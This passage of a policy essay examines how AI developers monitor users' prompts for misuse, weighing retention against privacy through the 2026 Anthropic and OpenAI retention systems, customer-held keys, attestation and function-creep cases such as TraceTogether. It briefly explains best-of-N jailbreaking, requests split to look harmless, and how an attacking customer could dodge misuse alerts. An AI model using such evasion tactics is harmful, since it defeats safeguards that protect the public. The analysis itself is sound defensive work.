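Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less data can leave the logs without the detail needed to trace an incident, while collecting more increases the risk to privacy. They add that a developer may not know beforehand which measurements will be needed to judge how serious an incident was. They advise balancing the principles according to the system's risks, what is technically feasible and what the law requires. This is sensible, but it won't help a developer decide whether to keep prompts for three days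 or three hundred.

A developer could reduce the conflict by deleting most prompts quickly and keeping only those linked to an incident it has detected. That would work for a failure that people notice at once. It would not have helped the heart patient unless the developer had kept all prompts for at least six weeks.

### How much of a fixed purpose this side accepts

Supporters of broad monitoring accept limits on it. Stein and colleagues think any direct monitoring of usage data requires consent or privacy-preserving techniques, and want as few employees as possible to see personal data. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom. They also mention arguments for monitoring only businesses that run autonomous AI agents or work in high-risk industries, and suggest that consumer products may need less monitoring because they affect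 people's privacy more directly.

This last idea bears on the 2026 dispute over business customers' prompts. These researchers would most like developers to understand how customers such as a bank running hundreds of AI agents use their systems, so Anthropic's retention requirement fits their priorities fairly well. But a bank's or hospital's prompts contain a lot of information about its customers or patients, who made no agreement with the developer.

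Researchers built WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, from users who agreed to share them. Such data is useful for studying whether people rely on chatbots too much, but competent fraudsters won't volunteer their conversations. Monitoring for misuse has to include people who would refuse consent, so it needs other protections, such as pseudonyms and strict limits on access.

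The researchers also disagree about reuse. Sidhu and colleagues write in one of their guidelines that the purpose of collecting monitoring data must be clearly specified and limited to detecting and documenting incidents. This narrow purpose would exclude training a chatbot on the data, and also the kind of research on jobs that Pratt and Tanjaya want developers to support. Stein and colleagues go further, and suggest that differences in how much men and women use AI could help predict economic inequality between them.

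Broad monitoring conflicts with a fixed purpose mainly because of its method. Stein and colleagues describe a cycle in which a government requests some data, analyses them and uses the results to decide what to request next. The government therefore can't state the purpose of each later request until it has seen the results of the previous one.

This conflict is less of a problem for totals. The GDPR allows data to be reused for statistics on the same terms as for research, so a developer that applies the same safeguards could answer a new question about usage in hospitals by producing a new table. The conflict remains when answering a new question requires someone to go back through individual conversations or identify who wrote them.

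### What monitoring has caught

The clearest evidence that more data makes people safer comes from cases in which developers caught organised attackers. Stein and colleagues cite two OpenAI reports from 2024, one about hackers linked to governments and the other about covert influence campaigns. OpenAI closed the accounts involved, but it judged at the time that its models gave the hackers only limited help, so closing their accounts may not have prevented much harm. Models are far more capable now, so the same detection would probably prevent more harm.

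Reports like these can't show how much a developer missed. Totals of closed accounts, such as Anthropic's, which cover more than misuse, can't show this either. Published policies are not a much better guide. Sidhu and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that seven explicitly mention monitoring users. Anthropic's is not one of the seven, although the company does monitor its users.

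In a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, Yan and others found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. Sidhu and colleagues take this as evidence of gaps in automated coverage, and better monitors might well close some of those gaps. But the figure also shows the value of giving people an easy way to complain, which doesn't require storing anyone else's conversations. The share could be quite different for misuse, because incidents in cloud services are often technical faults that customers notice quickly, while victims of a scam may never learn that the scammer used a chatbot.

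Harms that are spread thinly across many people are harder still for a developer to detect, and Sidhu and colleagues think finding them depends entirely on reports from those affected. The Partnership on AI's *Tech industry leaders can shape responsible AI beyond model deployment* says that people learn of such harms mainly through "ad hoc investigative reporting". According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, documented AI incidents are increasing, and developers became less transparent in 2025. It is hard to conclude much from the increase in incidents, because AI use has grown enormously and more people are looking for them.

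More data can even make detection worse, because every extra signal produces alerts that somebody has to check. Sidhu and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which reviewers become so used to false alarms that they overlook a real one. A developer that doubles its logs without hiring more reviewers may read a smaller share of the entries that matter.

Other industries have been investigating incidents for longer. Stein and Dunlop report that accident investigation sharply reduced deaths in transport, but only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a standard corrective action follows. Both examples suggest that the benefit comes from what organisations do with the information. Both also involve investigating accidents that have already happened. Airlines don't record every passenger's conversations in case one becomes relevant to a crash investigation.

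The US Food and Drug Administration is a closer parallel to broad monitoring. It watches for drugs' effects across the whole population, links them to individual doctors' observations, and can add a warning label or withdraw a drug. But it can learn about a drug's side effects without knowing what each patient told their doctor.

The most useful comparison would be between developers that keep prompts for a long time and those that delete them quickly, but nobody seems to have published one. A developer such as Anthropic could supply part of it from its own records by reporting how many of the serious cases it found among business customers depended on prompts more than a week old. A large number would strongly justify Anthropic's 30-day requirement. If the number is close to zero, a week would probably be enough.

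## The case for technical limits on who can read the data

The third position is based on doubt that a developer's promises are enough to protect data. If a developer promises to use prompts only to catch misuse, only its own rules stop it from opening them for other reasons. New managers or owners can change those rules, and a court can override a privacy policy. In 2025 a US court made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times wanted evidence for a copyright lawsuit. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve.

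Supporters of technical limits, many of them security engineers and their corporate customers, want storage, encryption keys and access rules set up so that it is difficult to use the data for other purposes, even for a developer that wants to. Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the right key can read it. If a hospital holds the only key to its stored prompts, an economist at the developer who wants to study them has to ask the hospital. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technical guarantees of this kind are stronger and easier to audit than policy alone.

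Tetali works on privacy infrastructure at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the argument, but large customers want much the same thing. Eight members of a security group for the biggest US banks spent months working on it with Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the group's chief executive, Scott DePasquale, on the questions they had to settle, none of which was about purpose: who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look.

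### The 2026 dispute over business customers' prompts

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and designated both as "covered models", its term for models whose abilities create elevated risk if someone misuses them. They share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and only approved partners can use Mythos. Businesses that had zero data retention (ZDR) had to accept 30 days' retention for any work they did with either model.

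Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A filter that checks each prompt without keeping a record of it can't detect the other variations. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also stretch over many sessions and accounts.

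Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a company report in which Anthropic foresaw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt the same rule. OpenAI did not adopt it. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), in which software looks for patterns across related requests that OpenAI's staff cannot read. OpenAI promised to begin the roll-out in September and to publish a technical white paper.

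On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 customers with helping to design it. The customer stores the text in its own cloud account, under its own keys, and Anthropic's software scans it there. Anthropic also justified monitoring by saying that thieves had stolen some businesses' login credentials and that such thefts are hard to detect without watching traffic over time, a reason that should appeal to customers.

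In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default minimum for all six covered models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. Some headlines, such as TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, made it sound as if the June rule had ended. Eligible customers can use the three Fable models, but not the Mythos models, with ZDR in their own internal applications. This arrangement lasts only for a limited time while they move to EFS, and Anthropic may withdraw it. Customers that move to EFS must still keep their prompts and responses for 30 days, as Metz reports, but they keep them on their own cloud service.

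Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November. It works with Claude on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and will later work on Microsoft's. Businesses have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form does not guarantee access.

OpenAI has also moved its system beyond the preview and now lists ZDR with PSP among the data controls in its developer documentation, for approved customers that set up their own storage. OpenAI has evidently written the white paper, since the documentation refers readers to an appendix of it. But the documentation mostly describes what the controls do and gives outsiders little help in checking them.

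The same documentation shows that OpenAI can resume retention by giving a particular customer written notice that a model is no longer available with ZDR. The customer's content then goes into encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages, and staff may not read it unless the law requires them to. A stronger measure, Safety Retention, applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep what its classifiers flag, and its employees may read it.

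So the two companies were closer by November than they had seemed in August. Both require a hospital to apply for ZDR, but they differ when the hospital wants to use the most capable models. The hospital keeps its ZDR with OpenAI unless OpenAI gives notice of withdrawal, while Anthropic requires a further exemption.

### What "zero" retention leaves out

ZDR has always covered less than its name suggests. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that several useful features can't work without stored data. If a hospital's programmer sends a large batch of requests for overnight processing, Anthropic keeps the data for 29 days. If the programmer uploads a file for repeated use, Anthropic keeps it until somebody deletes it or it expires. ZDR customers can still use these features, but Anthropic treats doing so as a choice to give up ZDR for that data. A programmer in a hurry could easily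 make that choice without knowing it.

OpenAI has similar gaps. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, and its machines may hold encrypted working data from a prompt for up to 24 hours so the model can answer a follow-up faster.

The safety exceptions matter more here, and Anthropic's is much wider than OpenAI's standing exception for possible child abuse images. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep for up to two years the inputs and outputs of any session its safety systems flag. A business that chose ZDR because its work looks suspicious, such as a security firm that tests clients' defences, is therefore among the most likely to have its text stored. EFS would help such a firm. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after moving the text to the customer's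 storage.

### One stolen access key under three designs

Suppose a thief steals the access key that a hospital's software uses to reach an AI model. Over eleven days, the thief asks how a certain login server handles expired passwords, then asks for a script that lists every machine on a network, and then for a program that sends out a large file in small pieces. The hospital's own IT staff could have good reasons to ask for any of these. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relays a similar example, in which each request looks like ordinary research, but the requests look like a cyberattack when someone reads them together.

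A filter that checks one request at a time would probably let all the thief's requests through. All three newer designs could detect them, but differ in what happens before and after detection.

| | Anthropic's default for covered models | OpenAI's PSP with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS with every option on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic, or in Amazon's or Google's cloud if the hospital buys Claude there | In storage that the hospital controls | In the hospital's own cloud account |
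| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The hospital | The hospital |
| What software reads | Prompts and outputs from the past 30 days | Related prompts and outputs | A rolling window of prompts and outputs |
| What the software produces | A flag on text that Anthropic can still open | An alert with a category and a severity | A "Safety Case" with the type of harm, the case's status and the flagged transcripts' ID numbers |
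| Who receives it | Anthropic | The hospital gets the full alert, OpenAI only the category and severity | The hospital gets the case, Anthropic an alert without the text |
| Who may read the text | A small set of approved Anthropic reviewers | The hospital's staff | The hospital's staff |
| How the hospital can object | It appeals, and Anthropic can reread the text | It checks its own records and decides what to show OpenAI | It reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic |

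OpenAI receives a *safety signal* that gives the type of activity without the underlying text. In its September announcement, Anthropic described flags going directly to the customer. Metz reports that by November, Anthropic was to receive an alert too.

EFS offers customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as separate options, so if a hospital turns on only customer storage, someone at Anthropic might still be able to read its data. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the hospital for storage. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that this cost would be immaterial next to what customers already pay for cloud storage. According to Metz, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software on the stored text in occasional 15-minute scans.

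Either of the newer systems would suit the stolen key case, because the hospital is the victim and wants to know. Its security team can see that nobody in IT sent the requests, while an outside reviewer might have taken much longer to work that out. But someone at the hospital has to be on duty to read the alert. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. Goldman Sachs can handle that work, but a clinic with two IT staff may not notice a weekend alert until Monday.

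The newer designs do worse when the customer is the attacker. A criminal group that registers a company and passes the eligibility checks would receive the alert about its own attack, and could report back that it had investigated and found nothing. The developer would still know that its software had detected something severe, and could close the account, but it could not check the explanation. OpenAI's Safety Retention would address this by once again letting its employees read flagged text. For a customer under serious suspicion, OpenAI's remedy would therefore be much the same as the one in Anthropic's June rule.

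PSP could also make false alarms harder to correct. Ordinarily, a user whose account OpenAI punishes can appeal by email, and the company may reassess. Under PSP, the person handling the appeal would have only a category, a severity and whatever the customer chose to send. A law firm that had asked about hacking for a client's defence might have to choose between showing OpenAI confidential material and losing its account. In August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that OpenAI had explained little about false positives, and Tetali lists appeals among the challenges of these architectures.

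### Logged access and group summaries

A provider can limit who reads the data without moving it. Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval and a secured workstation to open flagged requests. Under Anthropic's June design, staff can't read retained conversations by default, and approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled route, for example after a flag. The system writes each access to a log that the reviewers can't suppress or change.

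An access log doesn't prevent anyone from reading the data, but it deters reviewers who expect someone to check it. Who checks it therefore matters a lot. If only the reviewer's own manager does, the log protects a customer such as a hospital against a nosy employee, but hardly at all against a company decision to use the text differently. Anthropic offers eligible customers their own access logs, which is better because the hospital can then ask why someone opened a file. Logged access also keeps a person in the process who can distinguish crime fiction from a real crime. For small customers without a security team, it would be hard to improve on because it requires no work from them.

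Some monitoring doesn't need anyone to read individual conversations at all. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this, which Tamkin and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works in stages:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups summaries that have similar meanings.
3. Another Claude model writes a title and description for each group.
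4. The system drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

An analyst using Clio sees that many people ask for help with, say, tenancy disputes, but not who they are or what their landlords did. Tamkin and colleagues tested how much private information survived each stage of Clio's processing and found that almost none reached the final descriptions. In a separate test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the pattern of topics with 94% accuracy.

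The privacy result is encouraging, but the grader was a language model, which might miss the same indirect clues as the model that wrote the summaries. Clio suits open-ended searches, which are hard to fit under a fixed purpose. It is less useful for rare dangers, because the rule that drops small groups would also drop a lone attacker.

Clio also shows that a technical limit can depend on a setting. Anthropic has used it to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, where no single conversation looked like a violation. To act on that finding, the safety team had to trace the conversations back to the accounts. The privacy of the ordinary version, which doesn't allow such tracing, therefore depends partly on a rule about who may use the version that does.

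### Checking for unfairness without seeing anyone's ethnicity

Cryptography can do better when the question is narrow. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus et al., 2018) showed how a company and a regulator could check a model for unfair treatment while people's sensitive characteristics stayed encrypted. A simplified version needs only addition.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether patients from one ethnic group wait longer for appointments booked by its chatbot, but patients don't want the hospital to record their ethnicity. Each patient's phone writes down 1 if the patient belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, then splits that digit into two random-looking numbers whose sum ends in 001 or 000. A patient in the group might send 738 to the hospital and 263 to a regulator, which add up to 1,001. A patient outside the group might send 415 and 585, which add up to 1,000. Neither the hospital nor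 the regulator can tell from its own number whether the patient belongs to the group.

The hospital and the regulator both know, by code number, which patients waited more than a month. Each adds up its own numbers for those patients, and they combine the two totals. The last three digits of the result give the number of patients from the group who waited that long, provided there are fewer than 1,000. The hospital and the regulator can repeat the sum for all patients and compare the two rates.

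Neither organisation in this scheme can look up a patient's ethnicity alone, so nobody has to promise not to. The two could still do it together, so patients rely on the regulator not to hand over its numbers. The method works because everyone knew beforehand what to count, but finding the thief in the earlier example means interpreting text that nobody could have predicted. Running a large language model on encrypted text is far slower than running it normally, so PSP and EFS let software see the readable text and try to keep people from seeing it.

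### Software that scans text still reads it

Limiting who can read the data may address some objections to monitoring, but it does little to reduce the developer's legal obligations. The GDPR covers automated processing of personal data as well as reading by staff, so an organisation that scans European patients' conversations still needs a specified purpose and a legal ground.

A program that reads a patient's message about an affair and outputs nothing has not embarrassed anyone. Most of the misuse that people fear, such as an employee snooping or a sales team finding a use for the data, requires access to the text or to conclusions drawn from it, and both systems make that access harder. But people may also hold back simply because they are being monitored, as the German constitutional court feared, and encryption is unlikely to reassure them.

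A model has to process a prompt in readable form to answer it, so the text is also exposed, at least briefly, on the developer's or cloud company's machines before it reaches the customer's storage. Metz reports that OpenAI is in the early stages of testing "private inference", which would hide prompts from OpenAI even during that step.

### The developer decides what the software looks for

Even when customers hold the keys, the developer writes the scanner and so decides what it looks for. Anthropic says EFS looks for signs of stolen credentials and for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and Help Net Security adds AI agents that go beyond what their users intended. Those are only examples, and an update could add industrial espionage one month and copyright infringement the next, all while the text stayed in the hospital's account.

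OpenAI has recently widened its safeguards in this way, though not specifically in PSP. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes strengthening OpenAI's measures against people who train rival models on its models' outputs without permission, and bringing those measures closer to its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety reason is that the copy may lack the original's protections, but it also acknowledges an intellectual property concern. Software that looks for distillation protects both the public and OpenAI's revenue, and a customer would have trouble telling which purpose it was serving at a given time.

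A customer has some defence against this. It would notice if Safety Cases began to arrive about harms that nobody had mentioned before, and it could complain, or revoke access to the storage and stop using the model. But if a new search found nothing at the hospital, or sent its results only to the developer, the hospital might never learn about it. Storage and keys don't help in that case, so a specific published purpose is still necessary, preferably with a dated list of the categories the software searches for.

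The same limit on reuse also makes safety work harder. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not use EFS data to train models or classifiers. If the scanner repeatedly mistakes nurses' questions about drug doses for poisoning plots, the protection, working as intended, prevents Anthropic from reading the conversations to find out why. Anthropic has to rely on what hospitals choose to report. Supporters of broad monitoring would consider that a serious loss.

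### Images that the companies keep anyway

OpenAI makes an exception for flagged images because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Few people would want to abolish this exception. It covers one type of crime and OpenAI states it openly, so it meets the standard of a narrow purpose fairly well.

The promise that no employee sees customer content depends on a classifier being right. If a hospital sends a photograph of a rash on a small child, the classifier could wrongly flag it, and an OpenAI employee could then look at it. And once a company has a system for sending flagged content to human readers, lawmakers can require it to send them other content too.

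### Consumers get none of this

PSP is for eligible business and API customers. It excludes the Free, Plus, Go and Pro ChatGPT plans, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for people with personal Claude accounts, because the company already kept their conversations. So a teenager who describes being bullied gets the standard retention policy, even though a bank may be able to encrypt its spreadsheet formulas with its own keys.

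There are practical reasons for the difference. Most people have no cloud storage account to connect and no security team to receive alerts, and reporting fraud to the person committing it would be pointless. Businesses also have contracts and can spend their money elsewhere. These reasons explain why EFS in particular doesn't suit consumers, but not why consumers couldn't have an equivalent of the access logs that Anthropic offers to eligible organisations. Such logs would tell consumers when an employee had opened one of their conversations. The developer could delay the notice during an investigation.

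Apple has shown that ordinary users can have strong technical protection too. It designed its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle difficult AI requests from iPhones, to delete the data after answering and to keep it unreadable to Apple's own staff. This design doesn't address the hardest part of the problem, because servers that delete each request can't look for a pattern over eleven days. Gogia makes this point about PSP, noting that a system can't detect behaviour over time without keeping some record of it.

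### What remote attestation could verify

Gogia also thinks the architecture is entirely feasible and verification is the difficult part. A customer can inspect its own storage settings but can't see whether the scanner sends back two words or the whole conversation. *Remote attestation*, which Tetali discusses, lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere which software it is running.

It relies on a processor with a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. When a program starts there, the processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the scanner it approved. If they match, the hospital releases the key that decrypts its stored prompts. If the developer changes one line of the scanner,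 the fingerprint changes and the hospital's system can refuse to release the key.

This would partly address the worry that a scanner's scope could quietly widen. The hospital would know that the software had changed, but it couldn't tell from the fingerprint what the software does. To find out, someone has to examine the source code and confirm that it produces the same fingerprint. Apple publishes its server software for researchers to inspect, and iPhones send requests only to servers whose software is in the public log. An AI developer would be reluctant to publish a misuse scanner in full, since attackers would study it too. The developer could instead publish only the fingerprint and the list of harms, and let an independent auditor examine the code.

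If the scanner is itself a language model, even the auditor would struggle to determine everything it looks for. Its code may be a few hundred lines that ask the model whether the input looks dangerous, so what it flags depends on its instructions and on billions of numerical weights. The fingerprint can include both, so the hospital would know that they had not changed, but nobody can read the weights and list everything the model would flag. The auditor could more easily confirm that the program cannot send out anything longer than a category and a severity.

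Software updates, another of Tetali's open problems, make this slower. Attackers change their methods quickly, so the developer will want to update the scanner often, possibly on the same day a new method appears. A customer that insists on auditing each update first would run an outdated scanner until the audit is done. A customer that accepts every update automatically would have a record of each change but little protection from a bad one.

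The hardware can fail as well. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret signing keys by tapping the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Someone with such a key can fake an attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most criminals lack but the company that owns the data centre has.

Neither OpenAI in its August announcement nor Anthropic in its September one promised customers attestation. If they add it, a hospital could confirm that an approved program read its prompts and output only a short signal. But the hospital could not check what the developer did with the signal afterwards, such as whether the developer kept the words "cyberattack, severe" beside the hospital's name for a week or seven years.

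## How monitoring purposes change over time

A developer can later use stored prompts for a purpose it hadn't considered when it stored them. *Purpose drift*, which scholars usually call function creep, means using monitoring, gradually or suddenly, for purposes other than those the organisation first stated. A company might install electronic gates to control who enters its site and later use the gate records to find out which workers arrive late.

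### What counts as drift

Hundreds of publications a year use the phrase "function creep", but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The gates' proper activity is keeping strangers out. Using them to check timekeeping changes that activity, but the change is easy to miss because the gates record the same times as before. The change is contestable because workers might well object if they knew.

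In an earlier draft, Koops distinguished creep from innovation. People who complain about creep dislike the new use, but they also dislike that nobody has acknowledged it as a change big enough to need discussion. If the company consulted its workers before checking their timekeeping, they might still hate the idea, but they would have less reason to call it creep.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz thinks definitions like this make creep sound more unusual than it is. Companies build algorithmic systems so that they can repurpose them, and even the possibility of a new use can do harm. When the UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data company with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of passing data to American agencies. The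 programme said Palantir had no access to its database of aid recipients, but this did little to protect the workers.

Kornweitz is probably right that drift is normal. Stored prompts are especially easy to reuse, because ordinary text can be used to answer almost any question about the person who wrote it. But some kinds of drift are much worse than others. An organisation that announces a change gives people a chance to object or leave. People get no such chance if the organisation keeps its wording but interprets it more broadly, so that "safety" covers phishing in spring and industrial espionage by autumn, though the organisation can claim that it kept its word. If it uses the data in a way that its published words don't cover and tells nobody, it has broken its promise. Outsiders usually learn of an unannounced use through a leak, a lawsuit or a chance question in parliament.

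Announcing a new use for people's data protects them much less if they can't refuse to provide it. The EU set up Eurodac, its asylum database, to work out which country should handle an asylum claim. A 2013 regulation also let police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, request comparisons with the data (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Lawmakers did this openly, but someone who needed asylum could hardly refuse to give their fingerprints.

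To look for drift, a reader can compare the same monitoring on two dates and ask four questions:

- Has the organisation changed the purpose it states?
- Has it changed the data it collects, or how long it keeps them?
- Do different people or organisations receive the data?
- Can something happen to the person now that couldn't happen before?

Developers' published policies often state only the purpose of monitoring. A developer could start referring flagged users to the police without changing its stated purpose or the data it collects, even though the recipients and the possible consequences would change a great deal.

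### Singapore's contact tracing data

One well-documented case is TraceTogether, a contact tracing app that Singapore launched in March 2020, during the pandemic. Singapore later gave out small tokens that did the same job. Each device used Bluetooth to record which other devices had been nearby for some time. It encrypted the record, deleted it after 25 days and never logged the user's location. The government also published the code. According to Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021), the government promised to use the data only to contain the virus.

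In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's TraceTogether app, said the government had no intention of using it to catch people breaking existing rules, according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*. On 4 January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain the app's data for criminal investigations. Section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets the police order anyone to produce data, and TraceTogether had no exemption. The police had already asked for the data in a murder case. On 5 January Balakrishnan (2021) admitted in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

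The data had stayed the same, but users now knew that the police could receive them and that prosecution could follow. The police already had the power to demand the data when the app launched, so the problem was the promise made to users.

Nobody seems to have planned this change. The app's designers had protected users against tracking, and there is no sign that those protections failed, but an officer with a legal order could ask for the phone. The minister who made the promise hadn't checked which existing laws could override it. Several ministers had made the same promise since at least mid-2020, and Lim (2021), speaking for the opposition in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, asked why nobody in government had corrected it for months.

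The government acknowledged its error on 8 January in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement hosted by Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. On 2 February, Parliament passed a law that let public agencies use the personal data only for contact tracing, except when investigating or prosecuting seven categories of serious offence, such as terrorism, kidnapping and causing death (MDDI, *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, 2021). This limit overrode every other written law, including the power that had caused the problem. An official who misused the data could face a fine of up to $20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The restrictions did not cover anonymised totals, such as the number of check-ins at a shopping mall (Smart Nation, *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*).

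The debate on the bill also showed how quickly people find new uses for data once they exist. Various members wanted to add offences such as outrage of modesty (a form of sexual assault) and crimes against vulnerable people. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, agreed that the data would help to solve those crimes but refused to add them because they were less serious than the seven categories on the list. Lim particularly approved of the rule that only Parliament could change the list, but she was less happy with its wording, because one category was serious sexual assault "such as" rape, which left it unclear what else might count. Tan answered that the category covered only rape and sexual assault by penetration. He also conceded that if prosecutors tried a serious and a minor offence together, keeping the data for the two apart would not be feasible.

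The police gained very little from their access to TraceTogether data. They had asked for it once, for a murder in May 2020, and Tan said they got nothing useful because the suspect's phone didn't have the app. By April 2022 they had not used the data in any other investigation, according to *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (Shanmugam, 2022). Tan's best argument for the access was the hypothetical case of a terrorist attack in which contact records could reveal the other attackers in time to stop them. That could justify keeping the power for rare cases, but it doesn't explain why the government promised not to have it.

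It is hard to tell how much the episode reduced trust. In a November 2020 survey that CSIS cites, 68% of Singaporeans had quite high or very high confidence that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. After the disclosure, some people said they felt cheated. Yet Balakrishnan (2021) told Parliament in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* that only 1,155 of about 4.9 million users had asked to leave the programme by the end of April 2021. This low number is limited evidence of trust, because the government was planning to require TraceTogether for entry to workplaces and schools, and migrant workers already had to take part. People who had lost confidence could also stay enrolled but turn off Bluetooth or leave the token at home.

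### When the purpose stays and the safeguards weaken

Organisations can also weaken the protections around monitoring without changing its purpose. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi calls these changes "safeguard rollbacks" and gives examples from Swedish surveillance law in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

A 2007 law let the Swedish Security Service watch people to prevent terrorism and certain other crimes, but only if there were "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit one. An evaluation found that this requirement was hard to meet, because evidence about future crimes is scarce and finding some usually meant opening an ordinary criminal investigation. In 2015 lawmakers lowered the requirement to a "significant risk". They lowered it further for members and supporters of organisations that posed such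 a risk. The aim was still to prevent serious crime, but the service could now watch people on weaker evidence.

Sweden loosened its rules on signals intelligence (the interception of communications) in smaller steps. In 2008 lawmakers let the country's defence radio agency tap cables that cross the border. After a fierce public backlash, the government barred the police and the Security Service from directing the collection. They gained that power in 2013, on condition that they received nothing about matters under criminal investigation. The government later found this condition impractical and in 2019 replaced it with a rule against using the material in criminal investigations. Each change was easy to defend and concerned a technical rule that few voters would have followed.

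The four questions could miss a rollback of this kind, so a reader should compare the safeguards too. Suppose an AI developer lowered the score at which an employee reads a conversation, or let reviewers open flagged text without a manager's approval. The stated purpose, data, recipients and penalties might all stay the same, but employees would read far more people's conversations. The developer could plausibly describe the change as a way to catch more misuse.

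### New uses for conversations with AI

AI companies have started using what people type for several new purposes, sometimes because they were forced to. Most of these purposes had little to do with searching for misuse, but they affected some of the same conversations.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that, if consumers allowed it, it would train Claude on their conversations and keep them for up to five years. Anthropic disclosed the changes in purpose and retention period before they took effect, and applied them only to new or resumed chats. Someone who reopened an old chat about a divorce to ask one more question would therefore bring that chat under the new setting. If people later withdraw permission, Anthropic cannot remove their data from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress.

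The wording has since become more reassuring. In October 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "will retain your data for up to 5 years". By July 2026 it was saying that it "may" keep the data in de-identified form in its training pipelines. This could mean that Anthropic improved its practice, or only that it described the same practice better.

Flagged conversations can also become training data, though less visibly. Anthropic lists conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy as a source of training data in its notice on model training, separately from those of users who have opted in. But on its retention page, it tells users who turn off the training setting that it will not use their previous or new chats for future training. The two pages are hard to reconcile when a user has opted out and then has a conversation flagged. For example, a crime novelist who had opted out would have good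 reason to think that a flagged murder scene would not be used for training.

The preservation order of 13 May 2025 in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ended the company's practice of erasing deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025), the newspaper hoped to find users who had asked ChatGPT to reproduce its articles to get around the paywall. By November it wanted 20 million conversations, a demand OpenAI criticised in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). The Times replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because the court had ordered anonymised samples and restricted who could see them.

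OpenAI didn't choose this use and had no commercial reason to want it. Its policy had always allowed for legal obligations, so it didn't need to change the policy. But users who had deleted conversations found that the company still held them, and a newspaper's lawyers might be able to read them. As in Singapore, a general legal power overrode a specific privacy promise. A developer can't promise that this will never happen, but it can reduce the amount of data a court could demand by storing less.

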